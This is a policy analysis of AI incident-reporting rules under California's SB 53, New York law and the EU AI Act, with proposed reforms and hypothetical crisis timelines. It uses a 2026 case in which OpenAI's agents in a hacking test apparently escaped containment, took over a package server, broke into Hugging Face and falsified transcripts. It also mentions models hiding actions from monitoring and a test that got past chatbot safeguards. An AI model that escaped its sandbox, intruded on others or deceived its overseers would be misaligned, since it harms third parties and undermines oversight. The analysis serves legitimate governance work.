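In the two best-documented intrusions of 2026, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after the agents had finished. It linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the attack ended, and it took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion at Services Australia.

OpenAI had procedures for responding to incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reproduces the company's description of them from about seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. The description includes formal response plans, some specific to AI safety, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. When an alert came on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. It was a hacking test, in which engineers expect to see commands that look like an attack, so the alert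 may have been easy to explain away. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags. That is a fair description of the outcome, though the red flags were harder to recognize in June than in August.

A developer that notices the event must then decide whether it meets a legal definition of a reportable incident. In California, an attack by agents that injures nobody usually will not, since Cal OES has said that even the Hugging Face attack was not reportable.

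The law firm act legal expects reporting duties to help in a different way, by leading companies to build better internal tracking and so detect risks earlier. This is plausible, and it would help even if no official read the reports. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face almost a year after the company signed the Code of Practice, which includes a commitment to track incidents.

### Arriving in time, with enough detail

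Suppose the harm lasts H days. The developer needs N days to notice it and work out what happened, then R days to send a report, and officials need A days to do something useful. The report can reduce the harm only if N + R + A is less than H.

Reporting deadlines limit only R, the time a developer takes to report an incident after noticing it. In the Hugging Face case, the harm lasted about three days (H) and OpenAI took nine days to understand what had happened (N), so even an immediate report would have come about a week after the harm ended. A shorter deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident while the harm is still going on.

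During an attack, officials would want to know which systems the agents are in, which passwords they hold and whom to call at the company. A developer can fill in all four items on the state forms without supplying any of this. The Code's first report is much more useful because it includes the chain of events and the provider's advice to officials, but the provider knows least in the first hours, when officials would most need that advice.

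New York may have a small advantage here, because its registration rules will provide the DFS office with contacts at each large developer. SB 53 has no equivalent, although Cal OES may have collected contacts when it briefed the companies.

### What Cal OES and the Attorney General may do

SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a company to stop a model, change a test or hand over its records. The office can review a report and pass it to other officials, but LawAI concludes that it "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior". In November 2026, advisers to the governor proposed an emergency shutdown power, which would need legislation. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* confirms that the state has no such authority today.

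Cal OES is better placed to warn people. According to a California State Senate (2023) background paper on wildfires, its State Warning Center operates around the clock and can alert every level of government. If an AI agent were opening valves at water plants, a call from the center to the counties might do more good in the first hour than an order to the developer. However, SB 53 does not require incident reports to go to the center. A report that arrives on a Friday night can't warn anyone in time if nobody opens it before Monday. Services Australia, for example, took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email.

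The governor has broader powers under California's general emergency law. He can proclaim a state of emergency when people or property are in extreme peril, and the law lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. He can then issue orders with the force of law and commandeer private property, which on a bold reading could include a data centre. There is no public sign that any governor has considered using these powers against an AI developer, and they would not apply to servers in other states, such as Texas.

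The Attorney General can ask a court for a temporary order, which it can grant within a day or so. But he needs a legal basis, and LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. He sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The FBI can still investigate a break-in as a computer crime, so sending the FBI a report might be the most useful thing Cal OES could do.

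### What the New York office and the Commission may do

New York's DFS office can make rules and, after a hearing, fine a large developer whose disclosure statement is missing. But the act does not let it stop a model or suspend a company's filing because of an incident.

New York's rules on sharing reports suit an emergency better than California's. The New York State Senate (2026) listed factors for the office to weigh, including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. California's officials, however, must "strongly consider" the risks of sharing. If a developer opts to report under a federal standard instead, New York requires it to send the office a copy at the same time, so the state would still know about the incident. Because the department supervises banks, it could warn them directly if an agent were attacking payment systems.

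The European Commission has the strongest powers. If its demands for information are not enough, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. The office must first consult a board on which every member state has a seat. *Article 93* then lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

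Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall, which are harsher measures, has no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore ask for a recall without evaluating the model first, provided that the recall was necessary and appropriate. It would probably want an evaluation anyway, to defend its decision in court. Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

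Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets no timetable. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can skip this step if the matter is urgent for health or safety reasons. A recall takes a model off the market, so it would not stop agents that had escaped from an internal test or affect a stolen copy.

Most developers will want to stop their own agents, and they can do it faster than any official. The power to order a shutdown matters when a company disputes the danger or doesn't want to bear the cost, but an order works only if the company is able to comply. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 doesn't require the full shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

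### Three crises counted in days

The table covers three hypothetical crises. Each involves a frontier model that is also on the EU market and whose provider has signed the Code.

| | Agents attack an ambulance service | Thieves exploit stolen weights | A group plans a poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of events | Begins on day 0 and ends six hours later | Theft on day 0, break-ins at hospitals from day 20 to day 80 | First questions on day 0, poisoning on day 180 |
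| Developer first notices something | Day 7 | Day 11 | Day 120 |
| Developer links its model to an injury | Day 7 | Day 45 | Day 190 |
| 24-hour notice under state law | None, as the danger is over | Day 46 | Day 191, if the group is still at large |
| New York report due | Day 10 | Day 48 | Day 193 |
| California report due | Day 22 | Day 60 | Day 205 |
| First report due under the Code | Day 12 | Day 16 | Day 200 |

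In a hypothetical attack on an ambulance service, AI agents in a hacking test reach the internet at one in the morning and disable a county's dispatch system. By seven, the dispatchers have disconnected it and gone back to paper, but a stroke patient whose ambulance came late has suffered lasting injury. The developer takes a week to work out what happened, about as long as OpenAI took in July.

Late detection limits a report's usefulness far more than the legal deadlines do, since no deadline can help when the developer learns of a six-hour attack on day 7. If its monitoring had caught the agents at five past one, the developer could have cut their access within minutes. The state laws would still have allowed it up to 24 hours to notify an authority, four times the length of the attack. The most useful call would have been to the dispatchers, but neither state law requires it.

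The report due on day 10 could still prevent a second attack, for instance if officials warned other counties that use the same dispatch software. A report about an earlier warning sign would help more. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its package server in early July, before it restarted its hacking tests, an official might have asked whether the tests were safe to resume, although Cal OES could not have required OpenAI to answer.

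In the stolen-weights scenario, the developer notices the theft after 11 days, the median detection time for intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated in 2024. Stolen weights may take longer to detect, because ransomware gangs shorten the median by announcing themselves and someone who has stolen a model has no reason to. The thieves remove the model's safeguards and use it to break into hospitals. A patient is harmed on day 30, and on day 45 the developer recognises patterns typical of its model in the attackers' code.

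The Code's deadline falls on day 16, before the first hospital is attacked. In California and New York, the theft becomes reportable only when the developer learns that it led to an injury, so the developer doesn't have to tell officials until day 46. The states' definition therefore delays the report by 30 days, more than either the detection delay or the deadline does. If the developer had never noticed the theft, the failure to detect it would have held up the report more than the deadline, even in Europe.

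A warning on day 16 would be useful, even though the Commission cannot recall a stolen copy. Running a frontier model takes a lot of specialised hardware, which thieves would probably rent, so police could ask cloud companies to look for the stolen model. Hospitals could fix their most obvious weaknesses. But the recipient of the report would have to know whom to tell and decide quickly that the danger outweighed the developer's wish for secrecy.

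**The poisoning.** A group uses the model to learn how to make and spread a toxin. It splits its questions among 40 accounts so that each appears to belong to a chemistry student. On day 120 the developer's abuse team spots the pattern and closes the accounts. On day 180 the group uses what it has learned to poison the food at a festival. Several people die and 60 more become seriously ill.

Police had two months to find the group and all the search and arrest powers they needed. But none of the three regimes required a report in that time, because no harm had yet occurred. Even a one-hour deadline would have made no difference, because it would not have started to run. LawAI observes that SB 53 leaves the disclosure of catastrophic risks to certain employees instead of requiring it from companies. An employee in a risk role could have lawfully warned the Attorney General on day 120, and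 the company might well have called the FBI voluntarily.

Detection is still a serious problem in this case, since the group took care to look harmless and the developer needed four months to realize it wasn't. After that, the definition of a critical safety incident was a bigger obstacle to reporting than detection was.

### Reporting as a way to gather evidence

It may be unfair to judge these laws by how well they warn officials during a crisis. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi, Chen and others published in November 2026, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to learn about AI risks. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The evidence SB 53 generates is supposed to make that choice easier for later lawmakers.

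This account fits the law's origins. The expert panel that Newsom convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, lists adverse event reporting, adversarial testing and outside audits among the panel's ways to generate new evidence. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), argued that developers' reports could help policymakers design better-targeted regulation and help other developers manage their own risks.

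If the purpose of reporting is to gather evidence, most of the failures above matter less. A legislature that meets in January learns about as much from a report filed after 15 days as from one filed after an hour. Cal OES can count incidents and explain what went wrong without the power to stop a model. There is also a case for keeping the number of reports small, because a developer with thousands of agents under test sees odd behaviour all the time and one specialist can read only so many reports. On this view, the office's statement to Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company is reasonable.

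The Carnegie study lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California must make at the outset, along with which companies the rules should cover and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks should be. According to the study, these choices will probably shape how the state manages risk for years.

Sorting reports for emergencies would give different results from sorting them for evidence. Officials responding to an emergency need to know whether the danger is continuing and who else is exposed, while researchers want to know whether the event reveals something new. The agents' falsified transcripts in July were not an emergency, since they were crude and easy to spot, but they were some of the most informative evidence of the year. The factors in New York's law, such as severity and continuing risk, would help identify emergencies. Cal OES would have to write its own criteria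 for both purposes.

California's lawmakers treated reporting as a way to respond to threats as well as study them. SB 53's preamble mentions both responding to threats and monitoring them, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff wrote that the reporting system was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Lawmakers also put an emergency office in charge of the system and added a 24-hour rule. New York's preamble mentions only monitoring, which fits better with the view that reports are for gathering evidence.

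SB 53 also has weaknesses as a way to gather evidence. Researchers learn most from frequent, minor events that developers describe in detail, but the act requires brief accounts of rare, serious ones. A system for warning officials could reasonably cover only serious events, but reports would have to arrive much sooner than 15 days. The Carnegie study cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases as proof that once-hypothetical risks are now real. There is no public sign that any of that evidence came from an SB 53 incident report.

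### What reporting has achieved in other fields

A report to other airlines could have saved lives in December 1974, when a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines.

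NASA's confidential reporting system grew out of that accident. Its analysts look first for hazards that need an immediate warning and send alerts to people who can fix them, such as the regulator or an airport. The system therefore serves both purposes, but it depends on reports of near misses like United's, which SB 53 mostly excludes.

It is hard to say how many lives NASA's aviation safety reporting system has saved. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, but ground-proximity alarms, better radar and flight simulators arrived over the same decades. NASA also warns that its database cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

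The Boeing 737 MAX shows that good information and full legal powers may still not be enough. In October 2018, flight-control software responding to a faulty sensor pushed down the nose of a Lion Air jet, and 189 people died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines emergency instructions within about ten days. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer around 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying, and in March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. The FAA had decades of expertise and could have grounded the fleet in a day, so it seems optimistic to expect more from an office that has one AI specialist and no power to stop a model.

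A cybersecurity case is more encouraging. From the spring of 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence spread a hidden back door through updates to SolarWinds' network software. The security firm FireEye found it that December while investigating a break-in of its own, and published the details on 13 December. The same day, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the product. The back door had gone undetected for about nine months, but officials responded within hours of FireEye's report. That report was detailed enough to act on, and CISA had authority over the computers at risk, though not over SolarWinds. Authority over potential victims might be a more realistic model for Cal OES than a shutdown power.

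CISA also warns organisations when criminals have entered their networks but have not yet locked any files. By its own count, it sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. Its tips come largely from security researchers and companies that watch criminals' servers, so this success is weak evidence of what compulsory reports from victims would add. It does suggest that a warning can work within days if the recipient already knows whom to call.

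The best statistical evidence concerns laws that require companies to tell people about stolen data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compares American states that adopted such laws at different times, and estimates that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. This modest gain probably came from customers who could watch their accounts and companies that wanted to avoid embarrassment, but a confidential report to a state office doesn't alert customers or embarrass the company publicly.

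## Proposals for faster and wider reporting, and the objections to them

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody, and state officials could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature enacts them.

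Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned these proposals in a September order. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency then wrote an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, professors who study AI governance; and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

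### What would change in SB 53

The recommendations describe policies and leave the statutory wording to legislators. In comments collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the incident reporting proposals after a quick first read but added that a lot depends on the details of the legislative text. The table shows the smallest edits that would put the four main ideas into SB 53.

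| Recommendation | SB 53 today | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 48 hours | 15 days from discovery | Replace "15 days" with "48 hours" |
| Report any loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Delete the condition about death or injury |
| Prove that the company can shut a model down | Large developers describe how they respond to incidents | Add a duty to test and demonstrate a shutdown plan |
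| Let the state order a shutdown | No such power | Add a section with the conditions for an order and the right to challenge it in court |

CalMatters lists the shorter deadline but no change to what starts the clock, so the 48 hours would presumably still run from discovery. The vagueness of "discovery" would then matter more. Suppose a company's lawyers take four days to decide that an event qualifies. Under the current law, the company can easily report on time whether discovery means the day its engineers knew the facts or the day its lawyers decided. Under a 48-hour rule, it would already be two days late if the clock started when the engineers knew. Legislators could avoid the dispute by copying New York's trigger, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

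Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news article, adds that companies would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 already has a 24-hour rule for incidents that put anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Replacing that trigger with the new one would narrow the rule, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If legislators kept both triggers and the new one did not require an incident to have happened first, companies would have to report some dangers that SB 53 leaves out until someone gets hurt, such as a user about to release a nerve agent in a crowded place.

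**Loss of control.** Rob Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the new rule would apply "whether or not anyone was hurt". Wiblin supports the plan and hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI safety. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also reports the extension and gives the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of an incident it would cover.

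The injury condition is currently the main limit on which incidents companies must report. The lack of a definition of "loss of control" has mattered little because people can usually tell whether someone was hurt. Without the condition, a company would need a definition to know whether it must report an agent that only opened a file it had been told not to open. Neither Wiblin nor the newspaper mentions removing the same condition from the category for stolen weights.

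Each company would need a shutdown plan checked by an independent evaluator. Wiblin says companies would have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model resisting or copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders reaching the shutdown controls. Khaberni reports that companies would work with their cloud providers on how to stop training runs, disable agents and cut off access. The state's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to stop, so the plan would do little against a stolen copy.

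The state could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds that the developer must be unable or unwilling to contain the danger. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would investigate afterwards. A 15-day reporting deadline would make this power nearly useless, because officials could learn of an imminent threat too late to stop it.

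Other recommendations would help officials learn about incidents that a company did not report. State-licensed independent evaluators would examine large developers continuously and give the state unredacted findings. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

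AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, welcomed the idea of classifying companies that spend heavily on AI research as "large frontier developers" regardless of their revenue. More companies would then face penalties. For example, a start-up that spent a billion dollars on training and earned $40 million could be fined for hiding an incident, which isn't possible today.

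### The race to pass a bill

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he wants it passed quickly because, although he trusts the next administration to finish the job, he expects it to take "five, six months" longer. The new Legislature meets on 7 December, 16 days before his deadline.

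On 1 December he said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The article mentions a bill by Senator Josh Becker on "pacing" AI development and one by Senator Jerry McNerney on safety standards and mandatory evaluations, but it does not connect either to incident reporting. It is unclear which bill would contain the 48-hour deadline.

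Newsom also said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for the new laws before they pass. An executive order can't shorten a deadline set by statute, but it could let Cal OES design a new form and plan for staff to read reports on weekends, which a 48-hour deadline would require.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, called the panel's work "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "full incident reporting" and "real shutdown authority" into law. His statement did not specify a deadline. Wiblin points out that it also left out the panel's proposed cap on the computing power companies may use to have AI design new AI.

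A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but takes effect about three months after the session ends. Under the state constitution, only urgency bills take effect immediately, although CalMatters reported that a special session would let the legislation do so too. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, so they could pass an urgency bill without Republican votes if almost all of them agreed.

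### OpenAI's request

OpenAI had proposed its own amendment three months earlier, in a LinkedIn post on 21 August. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company describing these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

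SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, so the amendment would require companies to look for incidents without widening their duty to report them. Requiring them to look may be more valuable than requiring them to report more, given how long OpenAI took to connect its agents to the July attack. But a company that detected such an attack within minutes would still not have to tell Cal OES unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The panel's recommendations would widen that definition, so a law could usefully combine them with OpenAI's.

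OpenAI's description is narrower than "loss of control". It covers only other organisations' systems, so it leaves out agents that take over the developer's own servers. It also joins its two conditions with "and", so an agent that disabled a hospital's network without reading any files might not count. In one respect it is broader than current law, because "could" covers failed attempts. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security to stop models from getting around internal controls, but that would require developers to prevent such episodes, not to disclose them.

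### The July attack and the four invented cases

Under the panel's proposal, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents broke into another company without being told to. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report would have been due on 22 July. That was a day after the company's public announcement, so the shorter deadline alone would not have given officials earlier notice.

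The wider definition could have given officials much more time. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of a package server. If that counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day the company resumed its hacking tests and four days before the break-ins began. Officials could have questioned the decision to resume, but they probably could not have overruled it, even with the proposed shutdown power, because OpenAI could say that it had contained the problem.

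It is less certain that the events of May had to be reported. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. If the law treated any escape from a closed network as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report this by around 28 May, more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but neither of these earlier events, because the earlier events happened on OpenAI's own network.

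The four invented cases show how much both proposals would leave out.

| Case | Reportable under SB 53 today? | Reportable with the panel's changes? | Within OpenAI's monitoring duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights and nobody has yet been harmed | No | Probably not | No |
| A criminal uses the model to black out a power grid, with no injuries | No | No, if the model only followed his instructions | No |
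| A user dies after following bad advice on a medicine | No | No | No |
| The model hides some of its actions from the developer's monitoring | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, depending on how the law defines loss of control | No |

SB 53 lists theft of model weights separately, so a court would probably take "loss of control" to refer to the model's behaviour, even though a developer whose weights are stolen has lost control of them in the everyday sense. Legislators who want thefts reported would have to delete the injury condition from the theft category too.

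The blackout is a realistic concern. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how four chatbots could help someone plan an attack. Two of the tests involved the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from every chatbot in less than 12 hours. The office acknowledged that it ran too few trials for statistically significant results. A developer that discovered a real criminal using its model this way would not have to report it under the panel's wording, because a model that obeys a criminal is still under a user's control.

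The death from bad advice is still not covered because the panel dealt only with catastrophic risk. CalMatters notes that the panel's report does not explore harms such as threats to mental health. For the model that evades monitoring, the law would need to specify whether a developer has lost control if it can still switch the model off but can no longer monitor it reliably.

### Would the reports be any good?

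A day after an incident, engineers often don't yet know what happened. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) describes a Reuters report of 29 July that an agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. A report due on 22 July might have named only one of at least two victims, and officials who relied on it would have warned too few people.

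That is a reason to require a second report rather than delay the first until it is perfect. Officials would have known which company to call and what kind of attack to look for even from a report that named only Hugging Face. But SB 53 makes amended reports optional, and CalMatters' recommendations do not include a compulsory update. Legislators could limit the first report to facts a company can check quickly, such as which systems an agent reached and whether it still has access, and give the company longer to explain why the event meets a legal definition.

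A company may also fear that a hasty mistake will count as a false statement. SB 53 already exempts statements that are both reasonable and in good faith, which should cover an honest error two days into an investigation.

One objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. If five developers each lost control of agents 80 times in a year, roughly the number of episodes OpenAI disclosed to the Attorney General, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or nearly eight a week. If each report took a specialist a full day to assess, the office would need at least two specialists. That seems affordable, but Cal OES has one AI science adviser, who also has other duties. The number of reports could also be far higher, because OpenAI chose what to count as a loss of control, and a broad legal definition might include every time a coding agent ignored an instruction.

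One answer is to let companies group similar events, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Another is to set deadlines by type of event. A company could have 48 hours to report an agent that left a closed network, used credentials it had not been given or disabled its monitoring. It could list minor disobedience in the quarterly summaries it already sends. A list like this would be easier to apply in two days than the current test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". It would miss dangers that nobody thought to include, so the law would still need a general category.

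### Duplicate reports and small companies

If the deadlines change, a developer could have to report one escaped agent to Cal OES within 48 hours, to New York's DFS office within 72 hours and to the EU's AI Office within five days. Illinois may require a fourth report. Ziosi and others, in a Carnegie Endowment study, describe Illinois's framework as inspired by SB 53, so a reporting duty is likely, but the study's description doesn't establish its deadline or definition. The few people who understand the incident would have to help write all these reports while still trying to stop it.

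The four short items California requires should not take long to write. Deciding whether an event meets three or four different definitions takes longer, so duplication would matter less if the definitions were simpler or the same. California's proposed changes would move it further from New York, whose governor wanted a common standard for both states. New York's office could narrow the difference by rule, but it probably could not shorten a deadline set by statute. Neither New York nor the EU seems to have proposed a similar overhaul of AI incident reporting, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several EU laws, mostly on cybersecurity and data protection.

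A stricter California rule could also make it harder for the state to spare developers from duplicate reporting. Cal OES can let developers report under a federal standard instead only if that standard roughly matches California's or is stricter. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, like the one planned for critical infrastructure, would qualify easily today but would have trouble if California moved to 48 hours.

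Another objection is that stricter rules help the companies that can most easily afford them. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, a technology executive, said of OpenAI's request that the company may be able to absorb the costs when its competitors can't. OpenAI said that securing its training and tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

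This is a serious argument against a monitoring duty with no exemption for small developers. It is much weaker against a reporting duty, because a report costs little and a developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold has already spent a great deal. Weekend on-call staff to meet a 48-hour deadline are a real expense, but a company running hacking tests on a frontier model should have them anyway. The recommended test based on research spending would also cover companies that can afford to comply despite low revenue.

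### Should this be left to Washington?

AI incidents cross state lines, and a single national office could warn everyone at once. Newsom also supports a national law, and asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The dispute is over whether states should have to stop regulating before a federal system exists.

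Attempts to stop states from regulating AI have not succeeded so far. In 2025, President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI laws, as Government Technology reported, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that a federal override of state laws is "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets, and he doubts that the votes will exist afterwards. He wants California's plan to survive, so his forecast deserves some caution, but the 2025 vote supports it.

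The federal government also has little to replace state reporting with. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a plan, reported in May, to let officials examine models before release, though they might not have been able to block one. The government's testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). The centre could not take over incident reporting quickly in that condition.

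Congress may still legislate. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI and called for legislation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill would need 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. Even if every Democrat voted for it, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks compulsory incident reporting to Congress is one of the few AI measures that might attract that much support. A federal reporting law might not displace California's unless Congress said so or the two conflicted.

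Lawsuits are a more immediate threat to California's plan. Wiblin expects companies to argue that it violates free speech, regulates conduct outside California or denies them due process.

The free speech argument has some precedent. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law that required platforms to report to the state how they handled categories such as hate speech. Incident reports differ because they state facts about an event rather than a company's views on a controversial subject. But requiring a company to explain how far a model increased catastrophic risk comes closer to demanding an opinion, so a rule that listed observable events to report would be easier to defend.

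California has a stronger position on conduct outside the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined animals, although most of the farms were elsewhere. The due process claim is that a shutdown order would take effect before any judge had reviewed it. Courts have long let officials act first in emergencies, for example to destroy spoiled food, if the owner can get a hearing afterwards. The requirements for compelling evidence and the least restrictive measure should help California's case. Legislators could also put the reporting rules in a separate bill, so that a lawsuit over shutdown orders would not delay the 48-hour deadline.
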